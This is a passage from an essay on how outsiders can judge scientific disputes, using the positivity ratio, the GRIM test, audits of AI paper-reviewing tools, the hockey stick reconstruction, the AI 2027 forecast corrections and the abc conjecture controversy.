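The 2005 article also included a survey of two groups of students, which any psychologist could have assessed. In one group, flourishing students had an average ratio of 3.2 and the others 2.3, and Fredrickson and Losada considered it critical that these averages fell on either side of 2.9. But two averages can fall on either side of a number that has no special significance. *The Persistence of Wishful Thinking* (Brown, Sokal and Friedman, 2014) used the published averages, group sizes and test results to work out how widely the ratios must have varied. The standard deviation in that group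 was about 1.8, which puts 2.9013 only a third of a standard deviation above the average of the students who were not flourishing. If the ratios followed a bell curve, about 36% of those students were above the threshold that was supposed to separate them from the flourishing ones. That calculation takes one formula from an introductory statistics course.

### What Fredrickson withdrew and what she defended

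Fredrickson and Losada responded in 2013 with a formal correction that withdrew the mathematical model and the predictions they had based on it. In a separate reply, Fredrickson granted that Losada's equations might not be the best model of human emotions, but maintained that positivity ratios were valuable and that newer studies showed they had a nonlinear (not straight-line) relation with flourishing. She wrote that the question of whether there were tipping points, perhaps even at Losada's values, "merits further test".

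Brown and colleagues answered by separating the possible claims, which ranged from the strongest, a sudden jump at exactly 2.9013, to a rapid change somewhere around 3, to the weakest, a bend of some kind at some ratio. They found weak evidence for a bend in two studies and no evidence for a jump in any. The bend nearly disappeared from one study's data when they replaced the ratio of positive to negative emotions with the share of all emotions that were positive. The critics had never disputed that a higher ratio usually goes with doing better.

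The authors had conceded the part of the dispute that most onlookers could not judge, which left an ordinary question about the shape of a curve. Fredrickson told the critics that the original data were no longer available, so they cannot be used to answer it. Researchers lose old data for many mundane reasons, so the loss is little evidence about her conduct, but it means the 36% has to remain an estimate.

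### Why the paper stood for eight years

By April 2013, other scholars had cited the 2005 article 322 times. Brown and colleagues wrote that they were surprised that apparently nobody had questioned the claim. But in 2008, Luoma, Hämäläinen and Saarinen, who were trying to connect Losada's work with their own, had already complained that the reasoning behind his equations was unclear. In 2011, the mathematician Andrés Navas published a critique similar to Brown and colleagues' but shorter. He wrote it in French for a mathematics website, where few psychologists would have seen it, and Brown and colleagues learned of it only after their own article had appeared.

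The article probably lasted because few of its readers could check it. Psychologists seldom study differential equations, and specialists in fluid dynamics have little reason to read about flourishing. Each paper in the series also relied on the one before, and the 2005 article hardly explained how Losada had reached his earlier results, so a reader who wanted to check the number had to go back two papers. The general message, that positive emotions are good for people, was also plausible. As in Hardwig's physics example, people who cited the article mostly took its result on trust.

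### Averages that cannot occur

Brown later worked with James Heathers, who also looks for errors in published data, on a check that needs no advanced mathematics. Brown and Heathers (2016), in *The GRIM test*, begin with an invented study in which 28 students rate, from 1 to 7, how strongly they believe that pigs can fly. The reported average is 5.19. Every answer is a whole number, so their total must be too, but 5.19 × 28 is 145.32. The nearest possible totals, 145 and 146, give averages that round to 5.18 and 5.21, so no set of 28 answers can produce 5.19.

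GRIM (granularity-related inconsistency of means) works because the average of a few whole numbers can take only certain values. With 28 answers, only 28 of the 100 possible pairs of digits after the decimal point can occur, so the test would catch about 72% of averages mistyped at random. With 75 answers it would catch 25%, and from 100 answers on it catches none, unless the paper gives a third decimal place. If each person's score is itself the average of three questions, the number of answers is three times the number of people. The test also works on percentages with one decimal place, for samples of up to about 1,000. For example, 29.1% of 847 people is impossible, because 246 people are 29.0% and 247 are 29.2%.

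Brown and Heathers examined 260 recent articles from three leading psychology journals. Only 71 reported data that they could check, and 36 of those contained at least one apparently impossible figure. They rated the problems as minor in 15 articles, moderate in 5 and substantial in 16. They requested the data for the 21 articles with moderate or substantial problems, and for nine of them received either the data or enough information for a check. All nine contained reporting errors, including impossible averages in eight, and two needed extensive corrections. These nine may not be typical, since authors who feared that a check would undermine their results had less reason to reply.

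Most of the causes were mundane. Some authors had excluded participants from the analysis but not from the stated sample size, or had overlooked missing answers. One had selected the wrong cells in a spreadsheet, and others had miscopied numbers from their statistics software. In one case Brown and Heathers were partly at fault, because they had mistaken a score that combined several questions for a score on a single question. They don't rule out that some of the impossible averages come from manipulated data, but they kept the articles anonymous because any particular case might have an innocent explanation.

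Their preprint unintentionally illustrates this. After the pig study, they give the results that its imaginary authors should have reported, including an average of 4.27 for a control group of 27 people. That figure fails the test too, since 115/27 rounds to 4.26 and 116/27 to 4.30. They probably made the number up by adding 0.40 to another impossible average, and the error doesn't affect their argument.

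A critic's GRIM result is therefore good evidence that something in a paper is wrong, if the critic applied the test properly. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) discusses cases, some from the comment site PubPeer, in which people misapplied it. In about ten minutes, an onlooker can check that the answers were whole numbers, that each score came from a single question, and that the sample size is the one left after exclusions. If the average still fails, the natural next step is to ask the authors how many people answered that question.

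### Programs that search papers for errors

Language models can now make checks of this kind, and many harder ones, on thousands of papers. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) includes a review in which a model flagged a physiologically impossible heart rate, which appeared because the paper listed its numbers in the wrong order. A critic can also use a model to produce a long list of alleged errors in someone's work, so outsiders need to know how often the items on such a list are false alarms.

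AI tools for finding errors in papers have improved quickly. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) collected 83 published papers with 91 errors serious enough to have led to a correction or retraction. The best model at the time found 21.1% of these errors, and only 6.1% of the errors it reported were among the known ones. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) used 29 errors in equations and proofs from the same collection. A single request to a model found more than half of them, and the full tool found nearly all.

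False alarms are harder to measure, because somebody has to check the flags. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, ran a checker built on GPT-5 on 2,500 published papers about AI. They examined 316 of its flags and confirmed 263, so about 17% were false alarms. They judged only 86 of the confirmed mistakes to be potentially substantive. The checker had flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of the papers. So if a critic reports only that such a program found an error in a paper, an onlooker learns almost nothing without knowing what the error is, because the program would have flagged one in nearly any other paper.

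The reliability of AI reviewers also depends on the type of error. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in copies of 30 recent papers and also ran twelve AI reviewers on clean copies. For most of them, fewer than 10% of the flags on clean copies were clearly false. The best reviewer in astrophysics found 71% of the planted errors, and the best in machine learning found 81%. But of the flags about mathematics, 30% were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. Those two figures may be somewhat off, because another program, a module of one of the tools in the comparison, judged the mathematical flags. They still justify caution in the hiring case. If the critic's fourth note is an AI reviewer's objection to the lemma, the committee member should treat it as a request for a counterexample.

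Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, reports better results. Castillo-Ramirez, a mathematician, used AI to check a few dozen papers in familiar areas. It flagged mistakes in five, and all five were real, including one in a proof that Castillo-Ramirez had published in 2023 and had long wondered about. Five cases are too few to establish a rate, but they show that the method can be useful when the person running it can check the results.

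High detection rates mean little without a false-alarm rate. *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях* (Гоменюк, 2026), a Russian news article, reports that 15 models found between 53% and 99% of the methodological errors in a set of clinical papers, while human reviewers found about 27%. The human figure helps explain how errors get through peer review. But the article gives no false-alarm rate, and a program that objected to everything would score 100%. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), three openly available models reported "clear errors" in most of the published articles they received, and one did so for almost every article.

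An audit of astrophysics circulated in November 2026 before anyone in the field had checked the errors it flagged. Its author announced that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in published papers. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) points out that the audit covered some 50,000 papers, but most got only a shallow screening for things like plagiarism, and the 872 errors came from a detailed check of 659 papers. Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist, looked at a few of the alleged errors in papers he knew. The first on the list concerned a claim that simulations of galaxies agree with observations. Torrey thought the wording was perhaps generous but supported by evidence, and found that the proposed correction relied on a single calibration of a kind that specialists generally avoid. A handful of items can't give an error rate for the whole list, but they are enough to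 show that nobody should cite the 872 as a count of errors.

Programs also have trouble detecting missing information. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and all the systems together caught 93, though Litvak did not measure false alarms. The seven errors that every system missed were all deletions. The statistical test that Fredrickson and Losada attributed to Losada's earlier work was also missing from the paper they cited, and a person could have discovered that by opening it.

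## Asking whether a real error changes the conclusion

An onlooker who has confirmed one of the critic's statements knows that something is wrong, but not whether it matters. In the hiring case, the candidate might admit that the lemma is false as stated. The theorem could still be true, because mathematicians often state a lemma more generally than they need, and the proof may use only the cases where it holds. If the theorem fails, the department still has to decide how much of its case for the candidate depended on it.

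People in a dispute often confuse three questions: whether there is an error, whether correcting it changes the result, and whether the wider conclusion depends on that result. Critics who find an error often talk as if they had refuted the wider conclusion, while defenders often point out that the conclusion is safe and then talk as if there had been no error. In the positivity dispute, the correction removed the 2.9013 figure but not the ordinary finding that people with a higher ratio usually do better.

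The most direct way to find out whether an error changes a result is to correct it, change nothing else and rerun the analysis. People did this in two long disputes, one about past temperatures and one about the future of AI, and got different answers.

### The hockey stick and its centring

In 1998, the climate scientists Michael Mann, Raymond Bradley and Malcolm Hughes published a reconstruction of Northern Hemisphere temperatures back to 1400, and in 1999 they extended it back to the year 1000. Thermometer records don't go back that far, so the researchers used proxies, which are natural records such as tree rings, ice cores and corals that vary with climate. Their curve declined slowly for centuries and rose steeply in the twentieth, so it became known as the "hockey stick". They concluded that the 1990s were probably the warmest decade of the millennium, and the Intergovernmental Panel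 on Climate Change (IPCC) featured the curve prominently in its 2001 report.

Stephen McIntyre, who had worked in mineral exploration, and the economist Ross McKitrick began publishing criticisms in 2003. Their best-known objection, in *Hockey Sticks, Principal Components, and Spurious Significance* (2005), concerned one step in processing the tree-ring data.

Some regions had far more tree-ring series than others, and North America had 70 for the earliest period. Mann and colleagues condensed such groups with principal component analysis, a standard way of replacing many series with a few. The first component is the weighted combination of the series that captures the most variation, and each later component captures as much as possible of what is left. Analysts keep the first few components and drop the rest.

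Analysts normally measure variation from each series' average over the whole period. Mann and colleagues used the average for 1902–1980, the years they also used for comparison with thermometer readings. An invented example shows why the choice matters. One tree-ring series stays at 0 for 500 years and at 1 for the next 100. Another swings between +0.5 and −0.5 from year to year throughout.

| Reference level | Mean squared distance, series with a late jump | Mean squared distance, swinging series | First component |
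|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 600 years | 0.14 | 0.25 | The swinging series |
| Average of the last 100 years | 0.83 | 0.25 | The series with a late jump |

The series with the jump is one unit away from its recent average for 500 years, so measuring from that average makes it appear to vary a great deal. Any series whose twentieth-century average differs from its long-run average gains weight in the same way.

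McIntyre and McKitrick tested the method on 10,000 sets of artificial tree-ring series that contained no climate signal but drifted about as much as the real ones. With the centring that Mann and colleagues used, the first component had a marked hockey-stick shape in more than 99% of the sets. With the usual centring, it did so in about 15%.

In the real North American data, the hockey-stick pattern came mostly from bristlecone pines, long-lived trees that grow at high altitude in the western United States. With the twentieth-century centring, it was the first component and explained 38% of the variation, but with the usual centring it dropped to fourth and explained less than 8%. By McIntyre and McKitrick's figures, the first component of simulated noise rarely reached 23% even with the twentieth-century centring. The real trees therefore had something in common that the noise lacked, and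 the simulations do not show that the pattern was an artefact.

### Whether the centring changed the curve

The effect on the final curve depended on how many components an analyst kept. Mann and colleagues had kept two from this network. With the usual centring and two components, the bristlecone pattern disappears from the analysis and the early fifteenth century comes out much warmer. But the appropriate number depends on how the variation is spread across the components, and the selection rule that Mann and colleagues defended gives five under the usual centring. The pattern then stays in, and the later step that matches the proxies to thermometer readings can still give it a large weight.

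Eugene Wahl and Caspar Ammann rebuilt the whole reconstruction with their own code in *Robustness of the Mann, Bradley, Hughes Reconstruction of Northern Hemisphere Surface Temperatures* (2007), which had circulated since 2005. With the usual centring and enough principal components, the estimate for the early fifteenth century rose by about 0.05 to 0.10 °C, well within the original margins of error. Versions with a fifteenth century as warm as the late twentieth failed their validation tests, which compare reconstructed temperatures with thermometer readings left out of the calibration.

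McIntyre and McKitrick had a good reply about validation, which was that for the earliest part of the curve, reconstructed and measured temperatures had a correlation close to zero in the years used for validation. Wahl and Ammann's own results confirmed this. Wahl and Ammann preferred a different statistic, arguing that correlation mostly tests year-to-year variation, whereas the reconstruction was meant to capture slower changes. An onlooker can't easily settle that argument, but it does show that the critics' stronger objection was about the curve's heavy dependence on a few pines in its earliest centuries, which changing the centring does not fix.

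In 2006, a US National Research Council committee led by the climate scientist Gerald North reviewed the field in *Surface Temperature Reconstructions for the Last 2,000 Years*. The committee agreed that the centring biases the shape of the principal components and recommended against it, but found that it had little effect on reconstructions of hemispheric temperature, since methods that don't use principal components gave similar curves. It also advised researchers to avoid "strip-bark" trees, which include many of the bristlecones. The committee had high confidence that the last decades of the twentieth century were the warmest in 400 years. It found it plausible that they were the warmest in a thousand years, and had even less confidence in statements about a single decade or year, such as Mann and colleagues' claim about the 1990s.

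The statistician Edward Wegman led a second review that year, at the request of Joe Barton, a Republican congressman who was sceptical of the climate consensus. His team found the criticism of the centring valid, but did not recalculate the temperature curve with the error corrected. Wegman told Congress that he was baffled by the claim that a wrong method doesn't matter if the answer is right. That is a reasonable standard for judging scientists' work, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know how warm the fifteenth century was. At the same hearing, North said that his committee did not disagree with Wegman's criticism, but that the scientists' claims could still be true.

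Bloggers later questioned how independent Wegman's review had been. A figure of simulated hockey sticks, for example, drew on an archive in which McIntyre and McKitrick had stored the 100 most pronounced results of their 10,000 runs. The bloggers also found passages that closely followed other people's texts, and in 2011 a journal retracted a related article by Wegman and colleagues for copying. These are serious faults, but they hardly weaken the finding that the centring was wrong, because the National Research Council had reached it separately.

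Later reconstructions used more proxies and different methods. The PAGES 2k Consortium (2019), an international group of palaeoclimatologists, applied seven statistical methods to a worldwide collection of proxies and found that the fastest sustained warming of the past 2,000 years occurred in the second half of the twentieth century. Many newer curves have larger swings before 1900 than the original, but the rise at the end still appears in the later reconstructions.

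Correcting the error changed the result slightly. The broadest conclusion, that people are warming the climate, never rested mainly on this curve. The National Research Council pointed out that reconstructions are only one line of evidence for it, and not the primary one. The claim about a whole millennium did depend on reconstructions of this kind, and the critics had given people a reason to be less confident in that claim than the 1999 paper implied.

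### The growth curve behind AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI systems becoming superhuman during 2027. An accompanying model by Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic estimated when a leading company would have a *superhuman coder*, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. In June 2025, the blogger titotal, a computational physicist, published a long criticism of the model after going through its code.

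One version of the model extends a trend in AI's *time horizon*, as measured by METR, an organization that tests AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task that an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human. The forecasters used a success rate of 80% and started from a horizon of 15 minutes. They gave about 45% weight to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before.

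If the first doubling takes T months and each later one is shorter by a fraction α, the time needed for n doublings is

$$t_n = T + T(1-\alpha) + \dots + T(1-\alpha)^{n-1} = T\,\frac{1-(1-\alpha)^n}{\alpha}$$

As n grows, the right-hand side approaches T/α but never passes it, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. With the forecasters' central values, T = 4.5 months and α = 0.1, that time is 45 months. The table compares this curve with one that keeps doubling every 4.5 months. The table leaves out a further speed-up, described below, that the model adds to both curves.

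| Months from start | Doublings on the superexponential curve | Horizon on that curve | Horizon with constant doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 4.5 | 1 | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 18.4 | 5 | 8 hours | 4.3 hours |
| 29.3 | 10 | 256 hours | 23 hours |
| 39.5 | 20 | 262,144 hours (about 130 working years) | 110 hours |
| 45 | No limit | Infinite | 256 hours |

The starting horizon does not appear in T/α. Titotal pointed out that an AI with a horizon of nanoseconds would therefore reach an infinite horizon on the same date as one that started at 15 minutes. Starting from 15 nanoseconds, the curve takes 44 months to reach 15 minutes and about one more month to reach infinity.

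*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, which the forecasters published in December 2025, derives the same limit and accepts that it looks bad. The forecasters reply that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because the speed of doubling should depend on how capable the AI already is. By that rule, an AI starting at 15 nanoseconds would need about 16 years for its first doubling and 163 years to reach infinity. This resolves the absurd example, but the date still depends on two uncertain numbers, and the original model treated one of them, the 10%, as exactly known. At 8%, which the forecasters later preferred as their central estimate, the limit is 56 months instead of 45.

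Titotal also fitted two curves to METR's 11 data points. Each had three adjustable numbers and both fitted closely, but one reached infinity by 2030 while the other gave a horizon of a few months. The forecasters said they agreed with this point and liked it, but they relied more on a conceptual argument: an AI that was better than people at coding tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, so if such an AI is possible, the curve must bend upwards at some stage. Titotal thought it unreasonable to expect infinite horizons. *The practical value of flawed models*, another reader's reply, reports setting the probability of superexponential growth to roughly zero because the curve looked suspicious, but still defends the use of imperfect models.

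### What the forecasters changed

The most consequential mistake was in another part of the code. In the model, AI tools speed up AI research by a factor that rises from 1.1 at the start to 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives. Titotal ran the equation backwards and got a factor of about 0.6 for 2022, which would mean AI tools were slowing research down. One of the forecasters had estimated a speed-up of 3–30% for 2022–2024.

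The forecasters traced this to a bug. They had meant to interpolate the *extra* speed, from 0.1 to 7.5, but the code interpolated the whole factor. Halfway through, the code gave √(1.1 × 8.5), or 3.06, instead of the intended 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or 1.87. The mistake made research accelerate too early.

| Titotal's objection | The forecasters' answer |
|---|---|
| The speed-up from AI tools doesn't fit the past | Accepted as a bug |
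| A widely shared graph did not come from the model | Accepted, with an apology, though they thought it mattered less than titotal did |
| The simulation does not use the curve fitted to RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills | Accepted that the write-up was unclear, denied misrepresenting it, and dropped this part from the next model |
| The superexponential curve gets too much weight | Rejected: they would now give it more than 45% |
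| The model is too complicated for so few data | Mostly rejected: leaving factors out would mean adjusting for them by intuition |
| People should not base life decisions on such a model | Rejected: the alternative is guessing without a model |

Titotal also had to correct a mistake, after calling the RE-Bench write-up a falsehood because it seemed to omit a parameter that was in one of its tables.

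Correcting the speed-up bug alone pushed the model's median date for a superhuman coder back by nine months. The forecasters also dealt with other problems found by titotal and a second critic, Peter Johnson, and made a few smaller improvements of their own. Together, the changes moved the median with Lifland's settings from August 2027 to November 2029, and lowered the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. The forecasters paid each critic $500. In their first reply, in June, they had said the criticisms would not significantly move their overall median, but they later edited the reply to say a significant change was plausible.

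In this case the error did change the result, but that doesn't settle how much it should have changed anyone's view of AI, because the forecasters had never relied on the model alone. When they published the scenario, Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030, later than either version of the model gave. He had sensibly added time for mistakes he might not have noticed.

### Where the forecast stands at the end of 2026

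The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the dates by which Lifland and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo thought AI had a 50% chance of being at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The first four rows below come from that list, and the others from later updates.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
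| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About a year and a half earlier | About a year and a half earlier |
| November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028 (range across all the authors) | Same range |

Lifland attributes his move to 2033 partly to the corrections to the model. Kokotajlo's move to later dates had more to do with events running behind the scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) puts progress on measurable quantities at roughly 65% of the predicted pace.

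In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the forecast back toward earlier dates, citing faster growth in time horizons and the rapid spread of coding agents. By August, the forecasters were conceding more of titotal's case than they had in December. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says that the time-horizon method has "huge weaknesses", including strong disagreement over how superexponential the trend should be, a choice that can vastly change the forecast. The forecasters now preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers, and estimated that events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace.

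The largest change came in November, after METR examined how much AI was accelerating research at the AI company Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR estimated Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising. METR also guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred from this that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, which would be five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They define a superhuman AI researcher as AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

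Outsiders can check only part of the evidence for this forecast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) writes that he largely confirmed METR's findings in an earlier post but has since become less comfortable with that position. He now thinks that computing power for experiments is a likely driver of the acceleration. He also objects to the wider conclusion the forecasters drew from METR's findings. He argues that faster AI research is evidence that companies can automate AI research, but doesn't show that the resulting systems would soon match top experts in everything else, since progress in other fields may depend on data that is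 slow to collect.

The return to 2027 does not vindicate the 2025 model, because the new forecast relies mainly on evidence that did not exist in 2025. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of that model's successor had assigned a probability below 4% to a speed-up this large by November. The return to 2027 does not count against titotal's criticism of the code either, because titotal had offered no rival date. Short-timeline forecasts as a group have done well, though. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of events and found that nearly everyone except the heads of AI companies had expected slower progress than occurred.

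### What an onlooker could have concluded, and when

By the end of 2005, an onlooker could reasonably have thought that McIntyre and McKitrick had found a real flaw and that it made little difference to the temperature curve. The climate researchers Hans von Storch and Eduardo Zorita had tested the centring in a simulated climate that year and reported both. Their opinion carried extra weight because they had also criticised Mann and colleagues, arguing in 2004 that such methods understate past temperature swings. By mid-2006, the National Research Council's report had made this conclusion fairly safe. Confidence in the longer claim, about a thousand years or more, had to wait for other reconstructions.

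The AI forecasters admitted mistakes almost at once, so in June 2025 an onlooker already had good reason to stop quoting the model's dates. But the size of the correction became clear only in December. Until then, nobody outside the project could easily tell whether a bug shifted the dates by two weeks or two years, and the forecasters themselves guessed too low at first. When the size of an error is still unknown, an onlooker can ask both sides for the corrected number and wait until one of them produces it before judging whether the error changes the conclusion.

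It also helps to ask how many things changed between the original result and the corrected one. McIntyre and McKitrick's finding of a warm fifteenth century depended on both the usual centring and a decision to keep only two components, and most of the argument was about that decision. The 27-month shift in the AI forecast also reflects many changes besides the nine-month bug, so crediting all of it to titotal's discovery of the bug overstates the bug's effect.

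Whether a correction is large also depends on what people use the result for. The forecasters give the example of someone deciding whether to go to law school, an expense that pays off over decades. A fall from 55% to 30% in the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 might well change that decision. But a government deciding whether to prepare for such systems at all would have had reason to prepare at either figure.

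## Reading the exchange between critic and target

Sometimes an outsider can't check any of a criticism, or can confirm parts of it without settling the main question. They can still read the exchange between the two sides, which in the hiring case consists of three notes and two replies. Goldman counted it as a weak sign of expertise when one side answers every objection and the other doesn't.

Fluent debaters can fake this. A novice who can't follow the argument can see that a reply exists, but not whether it is sound. Counting replies also favors whoever has the most free time, so a retired critic who is wrong may well outlast a target who is right but busy teaching.

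Some features of an exchange are harder to fake because one side can't produce them alone. For example, each side may be able to restate the other's view in words the other accepts, and opponents judge such restatements strictly. In the dispute over *AI 2027*, the forecasters first derived the limit that titotal had objected to and then explained why it worried them less, so readers could see that both sides meant the same curve.

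A productive dispute also tends to narrow. A critic may start with "the proof is wrong" and end with "the second inequality on page 14 fails when n is even". If the target agrees that the theorem depends on that inequality, anyone with the right training knows which step to check. In a stalled dispute, the critic keeps replacing old complaints with new ones, or the target keeps changing the subject.

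With careful reading and very little algebra, the committee member can also check whether each reply would make equal sense as an answer to a different objection. Someone could say "You have not understood the theory" in response to any objection, but "the lemma assumes that n is odd, as line 4 states" makes sense in response to only one.

The slowest sign to appear is whether other people come to understand and use the work. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional shapes, in 2002 and 2003. The proof left out many details, but by 2006 three groups had written out full versions.

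Mathematicians have argued since 2012 about a claimed proof of the abc conjecture. The dispute is a good test of these signs because almost nobody can follow the proof.

### What the abc conjecture says

Take two positive whole numbers a and b with no common factor, and call their sum c. List the prime numbers that divide a, b or c, and multiply them together, using each prime only once. Call the product d. As O'Neil (2012), in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved*, states it, the conjecture is that for every ε > 0, only finitely many such triples satisfy

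$$c > d^{\,1+\varepsilon}$$

| a + b = c | Primes | d | Power of d that equals c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 + 16 = 21 | 2, 3, 5, 7 | 210 | 0.57 |
| 1 + 8 = 9 | 2, 3 | 6 | 1.23 |
| 3 + 125 = 128 | 2, 3, 5 | 30 | 1.43 |
| 2 + 6,436,341 = 6,436,343 | 2, 3, 23, 109 | 15,042 | 1.63 |

For most triples, c is smaller than d, as in the first row. The exceptions involve numbers divisible by high powers of small primes. In the last row, 6,436,341 is 3¹⁰ × 109 and 6,436,343 is 23⁵. The conjecture is that such coincidences are rare, in the sense that for any threshold above 1, such as 1.01, only finitely many triples have a higher figure in the last column.

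The threshold has to be above 1, because infinitely many triples have c greater than d, including every triple of the form 1 + (9ⁿ − 1) = 9ⁿ. Since 9ⁿ − 1 is a multiple of 8, the product of its distinct primes is at most a quarter of it. The only other prime in the triple is 3, so d is less than three quarters of c.

### The step that Scholze and Stix rejected

Shinichi Mochizuki, a mathematician at Kyoto University's Research Institute for Mathematical Sciences (RIMS), released his claimed proof in August 2012. It runs to about 500 pages in four papers and relies on his own theory, *inter-universal Teichmüller theory* (IUT). *On the Formalization of IUT* (Mochizuki, 2026) gives a simplified picture of how it works.

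Start with the operation of raising numbers to a large power N. It respects multiplication, since (xy)ᴺ = xᴺyᴺ, but not addition. Squaring 1 + 1 gives 4, while squaring each 1 and then adding gives 2. Mochizuki takes two copies of a number system and links them through this operation, so that they share their multiplication but not their addition. If h is the logarithm of a number, the operation turns h into Nh. Mochizuki says that his theory provides a common setting for comparing the two sizes, in which they agree up to a small error E:

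$$Nh \le h + E, \quad\text{so}\quad h \le \frac{E}{N-1}$$

For example, if N is 10 and E is 18, h can't be greater than 2. In the actual argument, h measures the size of an elliptic curve, a kind of cubic equation, built from a, b and c. Limiting h in terms of the primes that divide a, b and c leads to the abc conjecture. Mochizuki states the comparison of the two sizes as Corollary 3.12 of the third paper and derives it from Theorem 3.11.

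In March 2018, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, two German specialists in neighbouring areas, spent about a week in Kyoto discussing the proof with Mochizuki. Scholze won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, later that year. In the report that followed, *Why abc is still a conjecture*, Scholze and Stix said that the proof had a fatal gap. 鹭羽 (2026) recalls the meeting and the report in a Chinese news article, *Claude一口气连破8大世纪猜想，横扫数论界*.

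Scholze and Stix simplified the theory by treating copies of the same object as identical, then examined the scales each side uses to measure size. Since the link multiplies sizes by N, any consistent conversion between the scales has to include that factor. The comparison then reduces to Nh = Nh, which is true but useless. Allowing a larger error avoids this, but in their view the error would have to be so large that the inequality would no longer limit h.

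Mochizuki answered that Scholze and Stix had treated objects as the same when his theory keeps them distinct. The two copies share their multiplication and certain groups of symmetries. He says that an algorithm can use this shared part alone to recover enough of both copies to compare them. In his view, Scholze and Stix removed the problem that the algorithm is meant to solve when they merged the copies at the outset, so the theory they refuted was not his.

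### How well each side answered the other

The dispute has narrowed to a single implication in 500 pages, which Scholze and Stix singled out. Mochizuki put the same implication first in his plan for a computer-checked version because it had received the most public attention. But the two sides still don't agree on what that step means. Scholze and Stix describe a simplified theory that Mochizuki does not recognize as his. In the 2026 report, Mochizuki describes readers who find it inconceivable that the abc inequality could follow from such simple logic. Some readers may well have told him so, but Scholze and Stix made a different objection.

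Onlookers have to judge a debate by what the replies contain, because the number of replies is a poor guide to who is right. People stop replying when they have lost an argument, but also when they think they have already made their point and expect the next round to go the same way. By a simple count of replies, for example, Mochizuki won his debate with his critics. He published a 65-page response to them in 2021, and *Report on the Current Situation Surrounding Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUT)* (Mochizuki, 2025) adds that Scholze and Stix refused numerous offers of further discussion.

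Mochizuki wrote the 2025 report after James Douglas Boyd, who had interviewed him for an earlier article, published an account of the controversy. Boyd wrote that Scholze and Stix had derived a contradiction from the basic set-up of IUT, before any of the algorithms came in. Mochizuki calls this false. He says their manuscript neither proves nor precisely states how the simplified theory relates to the original, and that they merely express confidence that restoring the missing details would change nothing. He tells readers which letters to search for in the file to find the sentence expressing that confidence, so an outsider can check within a minute whether it is there.

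How much this answer achieves depends on how one reads Scholze and Stix. They may be claiming only that Mochizuki's papers contain no valid argument for Corollary 3.12, or, more strongly, that no argument of this kind could work. Scholze has made the stronger claim too. In a comment under *Two Number Theory Items (and Woody Allen)*, a post on the mathematical physicist Peter Woit's blog, a reader quotes him as writing in 2020 that "there is just no way that anything like what Mochizuki does can work".

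To establish the stronger claim, Scholze and Stix would have to show that their simplification loses nothing essential, so Mochizuki's complaint has some force there. To support the weaker claim, they only have to point to the step and ask for its justification, which the papers either contain or lack.

The two sides also disagree about whose job it is to convince whom. Three months after the papers appeared, O'Neil, a mathematician and blogger, wrote that anyone who claims a proof is responsible for convincing other mathematicians, who have no duty to try to understand it. O'Neil was impatient, given the length of the work, but seems right about who has to do the explaining. Mochizuki cites a similar rule against his critics, from the European Mathematical Society's code of practice, under which mathematicians should announce new theorems only if they believe they can provide full details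 "in a timely manner". The rule applies to Scholze's stronger claim, but at least as much to someone who announces a proof of the abc conjecture.

### Who else has come to understand the proof

The four papers appeared in 2021 in a journal that RIMS runs and Mochizuki edits, though other editors handled the submission. By then the objection to Corollary 3.12 had been public for over two years. If the referees had explained why the objection failed, their explanation would have been valuable evidence. But journals rarely publish referees' reasons, so onlookers learned only that the referees and editors were satisfied.

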